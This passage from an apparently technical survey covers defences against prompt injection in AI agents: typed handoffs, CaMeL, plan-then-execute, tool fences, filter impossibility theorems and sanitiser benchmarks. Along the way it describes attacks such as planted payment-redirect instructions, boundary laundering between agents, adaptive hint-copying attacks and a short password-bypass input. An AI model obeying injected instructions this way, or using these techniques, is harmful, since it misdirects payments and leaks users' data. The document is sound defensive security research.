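How much this helps depends on how strictly software checks the fields. Wen and colleagues' main agent accepts any valid object in JSON, a standard format for structured data. They call the declared list a "best-effort interface contract" and acknowledge that text fields may still contain an attacker's words. A hijacked reading agent could therefore put a sentence about forwarding correspondence in the supplier name field, and the assistant would read it.

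A stricter check could require the name to match a supplier on file, or at least limit its length. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest such a limit for a coding agent that relies on outside documentation. The reading agent converts the documentation into a formal description of the available functions, with names of at most 30 characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an injection is unlikely to get through in this form, but the coding agent loses all the explanations and examples. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to pass data between agents as fixed choices and set fields, and warns that this greatly reduces the risk but doesn't fully remove it.

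The false account number would still pass a format check. The fields also leave out anything the developer didn't expect. If the real supplier wrote that its mailbox had been hacked and that customers should phone before paying, an assistant that received only an amount and an account number wouldn't see the warning.

### Typed values

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, remove free text from the channel altogether. Privilege separation is an older technique from operating systems, in which one process keeps the sensitive powers and the others have to ask it for things through a narrow interface. "Type-directed" means that the type of a value decides whether it may cross. The reading agent can return four types:

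- a whole number
- a decimal number
- true or false
- a choice from a list that the developer wrote in advance

The reading agent can combine several values into a record, which Jacob and colleagues call a handoff. The model provider's structured-output feature restricts the agent's output to these types. None of them can hold a sentence, so an attacker cannot pass an instruction to the privileged agent. Jacob and colleagues also limit the length of lists, because a long enough series of values could encode a message.

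This blocks the request to forward correspondence. Whether it protects the payment depends on the type the developer chooses for the account. A hijacked reading agent can return the attacker's account number if the type is a whole number, but not if it is a choice among the accounts on file, which don't include the attacker's. The agent could still inflate the amount or report a newsletter as an invoice, so the software would need to check the answer against the firm's orders.

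The list of accounts prevents the assistant from paying a new supplier, or one that really has changed banks, without the owner's help. Typed values also can't convey a supplier's open question well enough for the assistant to answer it.

Jacob and colleagues treat false information as a separate problem from prompt injection. They guarantee that an attacker can't give the privileged agent a new task, but the attacker may still be able to mislead the agent about its existing task.

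### References the privileged agent cannot open

In Willison's original design, the privileged agent receives only a reference to the untrusted text, which reveals nothing about its contents. The assistant can plan the payment without seeing the email, so the request to forward correspondence has no effect. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026) analyses a similar case from AgentDojo, in which a bill contains an instruction to pay the attacker a fixed sum as well. An agent that follows the injection pays the attacker and then the bill, whereas a fixed plan with a single payment command allows at most one payment.

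That one payment can still go to the wrong account. Willison (2025) acknowledged this flaw in his design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, after researchers at Google DeepMind pointed it out. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged agent has the reading agent extract the address, receives a reference to it, and sends the document there. If the notes contain an injection, the reference may hold the attacker's address, which the privileged agent can't see.

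The supplier's account number has the same weakness. A reference is in one way riskier than a visible number, because the assistant can't notice anything odd about a number it never sees. The controller can see the number, however, and could refuse any account that isn't on file. CaMeL, the DeepMind researchers' system, builds on this idea by tracking where each value came from and restricting where it may go.

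References also support fewer tasks than any other channel. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls and the same final response would complete it whatever the data contains. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, and so is forwarding a summary of them, because a reading agent can write the summary and pass on only a reference to it. Completing today's items on a to-do list is not data-independent, because the more powerful agent has to know what the items are before it can choose its tools.

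Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, hides untrusted results from the privileged agent behind references. The privileged agent can ask a reading agent a question about them and specify the type of answer. A yes-or-no answer strictly limits the attacker's influence to one bit, but that can still be enough to cause harm, for example if the question is whether to pay an invoice.

References can also leak secrets. Jacob and colleagues allow them alongside typed values, and let the reading agent read anything because it can't choose any actions. That reasoning holds as long as the agent returns only typed values. If the text behind a reference is emailed to an outsider, it could carry secrets, like the drafted reply that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about.

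### One reader per document

If a single reading agent processes many documents together, such as a month of emails, one hostile document can falsify the results for all of them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend a design they call map-reduce, after an older method of dividing work among many computers. In the "map" step, a separate reading agent processes each document in isolation. In the "reduce" step, ordinary software or another model combines the results. If a model with tools combines them, the results must be in a form that can't contain an injection, such as a number.

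Their example is an assistant that must find this month's invoices among a user's files and email them to the accounts department. Each reading agent answers only whether its file contains an invoice. An injection can cause its file to be marked as an invoice, but the attacker could have achieved the same by submitting an ordinary invoice. The injection can't affect the answers for other files or pass the assistant an instruction to send them. But the model that writes the email must attach the chosen files without reading them, or an injection in one of them could influence that model too.

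The same design works for screening job applications. A separate reading agent scores each résumé, so a hostile applicant can raise their own score but can't discredit a rival. If the employer also wants a written comparison, the privileged agent can write a template with blanks, such as one for how many more years of experience the best candidate has. Reading agents extract each person's years of experience, and a program does the subtraction. A hostile résumé could still make its reading agent report too many years.

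Isolation prevents any one reading agent from comparing documents. To find two contracts that contradict each other, the developer would have to know in advance which terms to extract from both.

### Three case studies with typed values

Jacob and colleagues tested their approach on three agents, chosen because each has to make decisions based on untrusted text. They built an ordinary version and a defended version of each.

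The shopping agent looks for a product that fits the user's request in WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Customer reviews are the untrusted text. WebShop has none of its own, so Jacob and colleagues had GPT-4o write some, and added an injection to one of the target product's reviews to steer the agent away from that product. In the defended version, a reading agent scores each review from 0 to 10 on how strongly it supports the product and on how relevant it is. The privileged agent sees the median of each score and the number of reviews.

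The calendar agent arranges a meeting by email with someone who may try to obtain the user's private appointments. The reading agent converts each email from that person into a list of time slots from a fixed weekly timetable. It stores the meeting description under a reference, which the privileged agent can add to the calendar without reading the description. A separate model, which never sees that person's emails, writes the replies.

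The bug-fixing agent repairs software from reports that anyone can submit. Its handoff is the most elaborate of the three. The reading agent chooses the type of bug from about 50 categories and estimates the size of the repair. It then lists suspicious parts of the code, giving each file's position in a numbered list and the relevant lines. A planner that hasn't seen the report uses this handoff to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks the best plan, but returns only the plan's number. The privileged agent then works from the handoff and the chosen plan.

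A 2026 revision of the paper gives these results:

| Agent | Model | Benign utility, ordinary → defended | Attack success rate, ordinary → defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

The design should produce these zeros, since an instruction can't pass through a channel made of numbers and fixed choices. Each test used one fixed injection, so the results mainly confirm that the agents worked as intended. They provide less evidence about false information. In the shopping test, a hijacked reading agent could score a good review as 0. Taking the median limits the effect of one bad score among many, but if a product has only one or two reviews, that score could decide the outcome. The privileged agent is given the number of reviews so that it can allow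 for this.

Utility did not fall in shopping and scheduling, because a few numbers or time slots contained nearly everything the agent needed. In bug fixing, the agent succeeded about a third less often, which Jacob and colleagues attribute to how much the natural language in a bug report contributes to the repair. They also needed considerable testing to find a handoff that worked this well, and a developer would have to repeat that effort for each new kind of task.

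### Letting a little text through

Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this loss in *Twin Agent* by allowing short pieces of free text. Their reading agent sees the bug report and everything the privileged agent has done so far. At each step, it can send a hint of up to 100 characters. Hints can be this short because the two agents share most of the context, so a hint only has to supply what the privileged agent is missing for its next action. The system cuts or blocks longer hints, has a model check every hint for injections, and reminds the privileged agent that hints are untrusted.

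*AgentSys* takes the opposite approach and withholds even the user's request from the reading agent. A reading agent with more information can send a more useful hint, but it can also leak more if any of its output can reach an outsider.

The two Berkeley-led teams both tested GPT-5.2 on bugs from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software problems. They selected different bugs, 180 in one case and 232 in the other, so the comparison is rough:

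| What the reading agent could send | Bugs fixed without the defence | Bugs fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61.2% | 0.0% |
| Typed values | 68.3% | 45.0% |
| Hints of up to 100 characters | 61.2% | 62.5% |

The first defence scored zero because an agent that knows nothing about the bug can't fix it. The hints restored all the lost performance, at about twice the cost of an undefended agent. On AgentDojo, where Hu and colleagues allowed 200 characters, overall utility also held up, but in the Slack setting it fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

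The design's security depends on short injections rarely working on strong models. Fixed injections never succeeded in the bug-fixing test. Hu and colleagues then built an adaptive attack that searched for hints that might persuade the privileged agent and planted a request for the reading agent to copy them. In a separate test of the copying step, the reading agent copied the hints every time. In the full system, malicious hints got past the detector in 57 of 232 runs, and the privileged agent carried out the attacker's action in 11 of the 232 (4.7%).

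When Hu and colleagues repeated those 11 runs five times each, the attack never worked again, so its success depended partly on chance. On a public project, however, an attacker can try again by submitting more bug reports. Raising the limit on hint length helped the agent fix more bugs but also made attacks more likely to succeed. Hu and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for any length.

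## What can be proved about isolation and about filters

Hu and colleagues could not offer a guarantee because their privileged agent reads text that a hijacked reading agent may have written. A system can offer a guarantee if its privileged agent chooses its actions before any untrusted text reaches it. The main theorem about filters, by contrast, is that some attacks can get past them.

### Plans fixed in advance

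Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a simple version called plan-then-execute. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before reading the calendar, the assistant plans two tool calls, one to read today's entries and one to email John Doe. An instruction planted in a calendar entry therefore can't add a third call or change the recipient. It can still change the entire body of the email, because the body comes from the calendar.

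The reasoning is short enough to write out. Let *t* stand for the trusted inputs, such as the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and *u* for the untrusted text. The model chooses the plan *A* from *t* alone, so for any two untrusted texts *u* and *u′*:

P(*A* | *t*, *u*) = P(*A* | *t*, *u′*)

This holds no matter how vulnerable the model is to injections, because *u* is not part of its input when it plans. No such equation holds for the values passed to the tools, which depend on both *t* and *u*.

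Security researchers say a system has non-interference when changing one set of inputs does not affect a particular set of outputs. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) proves a version of this property for programs that call language models, including programs that a model writes and runs along the way. Every value can carry labels such as "untrusted" or "secret", and anything computed from it inherits them. If two runs have inputs that differ only in their untrusted parts, results without the "untrusted" label have the same probabilities in both runs.

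The theorem's one exception is that untrusted input may affect whether the program finishes. Garby and colleagues prove that the two sets of probabilities differ by at most the average chance of not finishing. If each run has a 2% chance of not finishing, no trusted result can become more likely by more than 2 percentage points. They checked the proofs by computer in the language Lean, and the theorems describe the same program that calls the model.

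Full non-interference is too strict for many agents because, as Costa and colleagues note, an agent that might have read a secret could use almost no tools with publicly visible effects. FIDES guarantees a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which prevents the agent from copying secrets into public outputs. An observer may still learn something about the secrets from which tools the agent calls.

### How much influence an answer gives

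Many useful plans let untrusted text influence what happens next. For example, a plan might be to pay an invoice if the reading agent reports that it is due, and otherwise to wait. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls an attack on such a choice "branch steering". The attacker can choose which of the plan's branches runs but can't add a new one.

More generally, if untrusted text reaches the privileged agent only through an answer with *n* possible values, the log₂ *n* limit on that answer also limits the attacker to at most *n* ways for the agent to behave:

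| What the reading agent returns | Behaviours the attacker can choose among | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| One yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| A choice from a list of 16 | 16 | 4 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 10 |
| 100 characters of keyboard text | about 10¹⁹⁸ | about 657 |
| Free text of any length | no fixed limit | no fixed limit |

These are upper limits, and a privileged agent would treat most possible 100-character texts the same way. The limits also apply to each use separately, so a loop that asks one question about every email gives an attacker another bit with each email they send.

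Costa and colleagues build this idea into their labels, which record a value's type as well as its source. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block an untrusted sentence. Garby and colleagues instead require the program to "endorse" a value, which means relabelling it as trusted. In their example, a reading agent sorts an email into one of a few categories, and the program endorses the category so it can go in the subject line of a reply. A reviewer can search the program for endorsements and find every place where untrusted data has gained influence. Endorsing a value doesn't weaken the protection of secrets, which Garby and colleagues prove separately.

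### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which dates from 2025, replaces the fixed list of tool calls with a program. If the owner of the small firm in the earlier example asks it to pay the invoice in the supplier's latest email, it works like this:

1. The privileged model reads the owner's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program that fetches the email, extracts the amount and account number, and makes one payment.
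2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The privileged model doesn't see the email or anything extracted from it.
3. When the program needs to make sense of the email, it calls a quarantined reading agent, which returns only values.
4. The interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. A value computed from several others inherits the restrictions on all of them.
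5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. It might refuse to pay an account number that came from an email, or to send private data to someone who has no right to read it.

Like Willison's references, the fixed program blocks the planted request to forward correspondence but not the false account number. Only the labels and the policy can stop a payment to that account, and a policy that refuses every account number taken from an email would also block legitimate payments.

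The privileged model also has to know in advance what each tool's output will look like, because it writes the code that handles the output without seeing it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add this information to the tool descriptions in their tests, as CaMeL's designers had in theirs.

### CaMeL's results and its cost

CaMeL's designers recorded two successful injections in their own AgentDojo tests, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said to pay, and the attacker had changed the document. The designers had excluded this kind of attack from CaMeL's goals. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring counted the attacker's quoted words as a successful injection.

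Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL again on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. These are the shares of harmless tasks completed:

| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori with policy checks | 75.0% | 64.6% |

The policy checks cut the number of tasks CaMeL completed by nearly half with both models, though the margins of error are around 20 points or more because there were only 16 tasks, each run three times. In the attacked runs that finished, injections succeeded in 5 of 622 without the checks and in none of 588 with them.

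Most of this security came from the fixed program. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a user task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call that a program for the user's task would never contain. Those pairings provide little evidence about how well the labels and policies work.

Even so, two of the five successful attacks without policy checks came from these supposedly easy pairings. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The model wrote a program that would read each instruction and call whichever tool that instruction required. The program was fixed in advance, as the guarantee requires, but the attacker could use every tool in it, so a fixed plan protects the user only if it leaves out the actions an attacker wants.

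Randori keeps more of its usefulness because its privileged model is allowed to endorse specific untrusted data when it writes the program. The model first tries the program on simulated tools, so it can correct errors without reading anything from outside. Injections succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task to make whatever payment a file specified. Removing endorsement blocked this attack but reduced the share of tasks completed from 64.6% to 54.2% with MiMo-v2.5 and from 75.0% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus.

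FIDES also limits the loss of usefulness, by hiding a tool result from the privileged model only if showing it would restrict what the model may do next. Costa and colleagues report that this hiding lowered completed tasks by 6.3% compared with a basic agent when neither had policy checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed more tasks than the basic agent, 8% more with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, because the basic agent lost access to tools as soon as it read something untrusted.

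### Errors in CaMeL's tracking

CaMeL's designers left a formal proof for later work, and Garby and colleagues found several ways in which its interpreter fails to track data correctly. For example, suppose a variable starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change and CaMeL leaves the variable marked as public, although its value now reveals that the balance is not low.

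Another leak comes from CaMeL's response to errors. When a program fails, CaMeL has the privileged model write a new one, and the code that manages these attempts runs outside the interpreter that tracks the labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts could reveal the secret one bit at a time. CaMeL censors error messages to limit such leaks, but without a formal guarantee. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting untrusted text into a longer text removed its "untrusted" label.

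Programmers can fix errors like these, but small departures from a design are hard to notice, and a proof about the design protects users only if the software follows it.

### When agents call other agents

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but many newer systems have an orchestrator that hands parts of a job to specialised agents. Each of these agents treats the orchestrator's message as a request from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that this can defeat CaMeL's protection even when every agent runs it.

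In their demonstration, a user asks the orchestrator to send a colleague a summary of all job applicants on Slack. One agent reads the applicant database, which contains a planted instruction. The orchestrator has a quarantined model summarise the results, then inserts the summary into its message to a third agent, which sends notifications. The third agent's privileged model treats the whole message as a trusted request, so it plans an extra email that sends the applicants' details to an outside address. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering, because data that one agent treated as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next.

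They also prove that if a system has at least two agents and any tool that returns untrusted data, some user request will allow that data to shape an agent's plan. The proof assumes that the agents are flexible enough that a user can ask them to put one tool's result into a request to another tool or agent.

Their extension, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into a written instruction and accompanying data. The receiving agent's privileged model can read only the instruction. The interpreter forbids any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and it preserves the labels on data passed between agents. The set of actions the whole system can take then depends only on the original request and other trusted information, although untrusted data can still affect which branch of the plan it follows.

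This guarantee assumes that the agents form a tree, in which each agent takes requests from only one other. It also assumes that the interpreter tracks every dependency, which the current software doesn't always do because it inherits CaMeL's error with skipped changes.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the system on a version of AgentDojo that divides each job among several agents. They ran 949 attacked cases with each of five models and used no policy checks. The attack success rates include:

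| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Average of all five | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Boundary laundering explained every attack that succeeded when each agent ran ordinary CaMeL. But the benchmark wasn't a hard test, because GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any added defence.

On a separate set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, these losses averaged 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because the agents had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, a CaMeL agent can only follow the paths it has already written, so it can't add a step when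 a result turns out to need one.

### Removing tools after an untrusted read

Some guarantees are still possible when the agent reads untrusted text itself, if it loses its dangerous tools in time. Brijesh Dongol proved a theorem about this in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) and extended it in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*. He calls removing the tools a fence.

Dongol judges an agent by comparing it with an imaginary reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same controls and reads untrusted text as data, but never obeys instructions in it. The real agent meets the standard if, whatever an attacker can make it do or reveal, some attacker could get the same result from the reference agent.

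Suppose the user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a second payment violates the standard, because the reference agent would pay only once. But an injection that changes the payee does not violate it, because the reference agent would pay the same person if the email contained a false invoice. The guarantee therefore does not cover the false account number in the supplier's email either.

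The theorem requires the controlling software to remove every tool that an injection could call, no later than the first untrusted read, and never restore any of them. The agent then meets the standard for both leaks and actions, whatever its plan. To prove this, Dongol compares the real agent with the reference agent. Their behaviour can differ only if the real agent obeys an injection and requests a tool. The software has already removed that tool by then, so it refuses the request and the two agents continue to behave the same way.

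The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The plan is complete before the agent reads anything untrusted, and the plan, the controlling software and the user's own inputs are trustworthy.
- Each injected instruction leads to a single tool call, and the agent doesn't store the result.
- The attacker may decide which text the model obeys, but the moments at which it obeys follow a schedule fixed in advance.
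- For an agent that runs indefinitely, the model can't go on obeying injections forever.

The fence works only if the agent gives up its tools before it has read both a hostile email and a secret. Otherwise, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret out. Restoring the tools for the next task is also unsafe while the email remains in the model's context, but the software can restore them safely in a fresh session.

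Restricting an agent's tools can also prevent it from doing its job. In the AgentDojo task about paying a bill, removing the payment tool after the agent has read the bill blocks both the attacker's payment and the real one. A list of approved payees would allow the real payment and block payments to the attacker's account, but an injection could still make the agent pay someone on the list twice.

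The general theorem doesn't cover agents that consult a reading agent, so Dongol analysed examples separately. In one, the reading agent copies the user's private notes into an answer that the plan was already going to send. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn about the same kind of leak in a drafted reply. Removing tools wouldn't help, because the plan needs the call that leaks the notes. Labels can block any answer computed from secrets, but this also blocks legitimate ones.

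Another example is a support desk that releases order details if a reading agent confirms that a customer's email contains the right credential. An email that fools the reading agent without containing the credential could work for every customer. Dongol found a comparable case in records of Tensor Trust, a game in which players write prompts to protect accounts. A single 18-character input opened 43 accounts that he selected as examples. The support desk's reading agent should only extract the credential, and ordinary code should compare it with the correct one.

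### What a weaker filter cannot catch

These isolation proofs don't depend on recognising an attack, but a scanner does. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that developers can't always build an efficient filter for a model's prompts.

Their theorem starts with any source of harmless prompts that is varied enough to produce a great many different ones. For every such source, there exist a language model and a source of hostile prompts with these properties:

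- The hostile prompts can make the model produce harmful output.
- Generating them takes about as much computing as generating the harmless ones.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. A time-lock puzzle is a message that the sender can seal quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computing time, even with many computers working in parallel. Cryptographers have proposed several, all based on unproven assumptions. The theorem also assumes that developers can query the model while training the filter, but that the deployed filter doesn't have full access to the model's internal workings.

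If a filter can't distinguish hostile prompts from harmless ones, it must flag both at almost the same rate. If it flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it will catch only about 1% of the hostile ones. Changing the threshold can't help, because any increase in the share of attacks caught would bring an almost equal increase in the false alarm rate.

This theorem shows only that some model exists for which weaker filters fail, whereas the isolation proofs apply to every model within their assumptions. Ball and colleagues accept that the model they construct is contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. They cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million through an Ethereum contract flaw that people had considered theoretical. Developers can't use the theorem to work out how many attacks a particular scanner will miss.

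Ball and colleagues were also addressing a different problem, that of users who try to get harmful output from a model. Their result should still be relevant to a scanner that checks incoming email, because it depends on the filter doing less computing than the model it protects, as small classifiers like PIGuard do. The theorem doesn't apply to a scanner as powerful as the agent, such as the GPT-4.1 guard that Shi and colleagues placed in front of a GPT-4.1 agent. But such a scanner is expensive to run, and an injection may fool both it and the agent.

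Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters. If the model cooperates with the attacker by using a cryptographic key, no filter can separate hostile prompts from harmless ones in a practical amount of time. For some models and some kinds of harm, a filter on the output also fails, even if it runs longer than the model. Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite prompts, as a sanitiser rewrites a document. If a hidden watermark could survive the kinds of edits such a filter makes, then for some model, hostile prompts can survive those edits too.

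### Combining layers and repeating attacks

A second layer helps most when it stops the attacks that the first one misses. Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. Out of 1,000 attacks, the first misses 100. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10 of those, and 1% of all attacks get through. If both layers fail on the same inputs, the second misses all 100, and 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

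Most real pairs probably fall somewhere in between. If the layers' miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their failures is *ρ*, the share of attacks that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two layers that each miss 10%, this comes to 1% plus 9% times *ρ*:

| Correlation between failures | Attacks that both layers miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 10 |
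| 0.1 | 19 |
| 0.3 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 55 |
| 1 (same inputs) | 100 |

Two classifiers trained on the same public attacks are likely to miss many of the same attacks. A scanner and a reading agent that can only answer yes or no share fewer weaknesses, because clever wording may fool the scanner but can't make the agent output more than a yes or no. In either case, a developer can learn more by testing the second layer on attacks that got past the first than by multiplying two published miss rates.

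An attacker can also try more than once. If each independent try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Success rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Even if two independent layers reduce the success rate to 1%, someone who can send an assistant 100 emails has a 63% chance of getting at least one attack through. At a 0.1% success rate, the attacker needs about 1,000 emails for the same chance.

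In practice, attempts may not be independent. If a scanner always gives the same verdict on the same text, an attack it has blocked once will fail however often the attacker resends it. But with such a scanner, a 1% success rate might mean that one text in a hundred always works, and an attacker who finds that text could use it against everyone with the same system. By contrast, the few successful attacks on Hu and colleagues' agents depended partly on chance.

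A perfect test score is also less reassuring when an attacker can try repeatedly. Multi-CaMeL stopped all 949 attacks with each model, but Peters-Gill and colleagues calculate that the true attack success rate could still be as high as 0.4%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker with 100 independent tries would have a 33% chance of succeeding at least once.

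## Experiments on summarising and sanitising agents

The isolation proofs don't cover a reading agent that returns free text, because the privileged agent still reads words that an attacker may have influenced. The evidence for summarisers and sanitisers therefore comes from experiments. In the most favourable one, a sanitiser stopped almost every attack in AgentDojo. When the same researchers disguised and rewrote the attacks, 30% succeeded in the one setting they tested.

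### A sanitiser on every tool result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues placed two filters, which they call firewalls, between a GPT-4o agent and its tools. One, the minimiser, removes unnecessary details from the agent's outgoing tool calls, so that a hijacked agent leaks less. The other, the sanitiser, is a second copy of GPT-4o that receives the user's task and each tool result. Its instructions are to delete anything that tries to make the agent do something unrelated to the task, and to return the rest in the original format.

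They ran a standard AgentDojo attack and compared the filters with other defences:

| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Protect AI's detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request after each tool result | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Minimiser | 70.0% | 50.0% | 18.2% |
| Sanitiser | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
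| Minimiser and sanitiser | 58.4% | 58.6% | 0.0% |

The sanitiser stopped more attacks than the detector and reduced utility much less, since the agent still received the harmless part of each result. Benign utility with the sanitiser is 74.1% in the paper's main results but 67.7% in its detailed results, so the loss is either 9 or 15 points.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine user tasks on which the agent did worse with the sanitiser in at least two of three runs. In seven, the sanitiser had kept the necessary information but the agent still made a mistake. In the other two, the sanitiser had deleted something the agent needed. They conclude that most of the loss is ordinary variation in the agent. But ordinary variation should help about as many tasks as it harms. It could account for a 9-point loss, which is close to the margins of error, more easily than a 15-point one.

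The minimiser made stranger mistakes. In one travel task, the agent tried to look up the prices of four hotels, but the minimiser treated their suitability as uncertain and replaced them with four famous hotels, including the Ritz in Paris. Adding the minimiser to the sanitiser lowered benign utility by another 16 points and prevented no further attacks, because none had succeeded with the sanitiser alone.

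The same sanitiser prompt also worked with open-weight models. With Llama 3.3 70B as both agent and sanitiser, sanitising cut the success rate of another standard attack from 36.3% to 0.15%. Benign utility fell from 62.8% to 53.2% overall, but from 76.2% to 46.0% in the Slack setting.

### What the benchmarks counted as success

The paper's abstract overstates the results by claiming "perfect security" on four benchmarks. The sanitiser reduced attack success to 0% on τ-bench, a set of customer-service conversations to which the researchers added data-stealing attacks. On InjecAgent, which simulates single tool results, up to 0.3% of attacks still succeeded with GPT-4o and up to 3.0% with Llama. On Agent Security Bench, where the agent plans each job in stages and picks tools for each stage, the sanitiser cut attack success from 68.8% to 16.3%.

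Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the remaining 16.3% to the benchmark's scoring. Some of the attacker's tools do something harmless or return harmless-looking text, so the sanitiser leaves the text unchanged. The benchmark still counts any call to one of these tools as a successful attack. Their explanation may well be right, but they would need to separate the harmless calls from the harmful ones to show that security was perfect.

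They also found a more serious flaw in that benchmark. It adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan whether or not the agent selected it. In their example, an agent assessing an investment chooses a market-data tool and a portfolio tool, and the benchmark adds a loan-fraud tool to both stages of the plan. When they let the agent choose its tools freely, the attack success rate against undefended GPT-4o dropped to 9.3%, and the sanitiser reduced it further to 2.6%.

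The repair made less difference to Llama, whose undefended rate fell only from 62.6% to 52.9%. Llama often called every available tool at every stage, so it would have called the attacker's tool even without the injection. This also gave it a perfect score for usefulness, because the benchmark checks only which tools the agent called, not what it did with them.

AgentDojo had two problems that affected utility under attack. In some tasks, the injection replaced text that the agent needed. In the bill-paying task, for example, it overwrote the amount and the account details, so no agent could pay the bill, however well it resisted the attack. In other tasks, the scoring was too rigid. In one, the agent must send Alice a summary, and her inbox must contain exactly one new message afterwards. If the attack led to another message to Alice, the user's task counted as a failure even though the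 summary had arrived.

Repairing these problems raised utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2% for the undefended agent and from 68.0% to 72.6% with the sanitiser. The sanitiser's apparent advantage therefore shrank from about 7 points to 0.4. Attack success hardly changed, so the sanitiser keeps its main benefit, but the results no longer support the claim that it also helps users get their work done under attack.

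InjecAgent doesn't measure utility, so a filter that deleted every tool result would get a perfect score. On τ-bench, where utility was measured, Protect AI's detector also stopped every attack, but benign utility fell from 51.7% to 6.9%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench for security results and use their repaired version of AgentDojo instead.

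### Extracting only the data the agent expects

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a defence that gives the agent only the data it needs from a tool result, whereas a sanitiser removes what looks hostile and keeps the rest. Before a tool runs, the model lists the data it expects, along with their format and any limits on their values, such as an age between 0 and 120. When the result arrives, the model extracts those items, and the agent receives only those.

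Extracting only the data the agent needs works well for dates and addresses, but an agent summarising an email needs the whole email, which may include an injection. Yu and colleagues therefore added a second step for long text. They show the text to the model and check whether it tries to call a tool. If it does, they ask the model to delete the words that prompted the call.

They tested the combination on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three fixed attacks. These are the results for benign utility and for the strongest attack:

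| Model | Benign utility, ordinary → defended | Attack success rate, ordinary → defended |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 61.9% → 48.5% | 26.5% → 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.5% → 28.9% | 22.2% → 0.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.5% → 45.4% | 29.8% → 0.1% |

Yu and colleagues report average attack success rates of 0.34% or less. These averages count the runs without any attack as a zero, which lowers each one by a quarter. Averaged over the three attacks alone, the highest rate is still only 0.46%.

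The loss of usefulness is a bigger problem. Qwen3 completed 44 of the 97 harmless tasks, down from 81. About half of that loss came from the check on long text, since Qwen3 completed 62 tasks with extraction alone. Yu and colleagues found that Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, often mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. But leaving out the check let more attacks through, and the strongest attack then succeeded 4.5% of the time on gpt-oss-120b.

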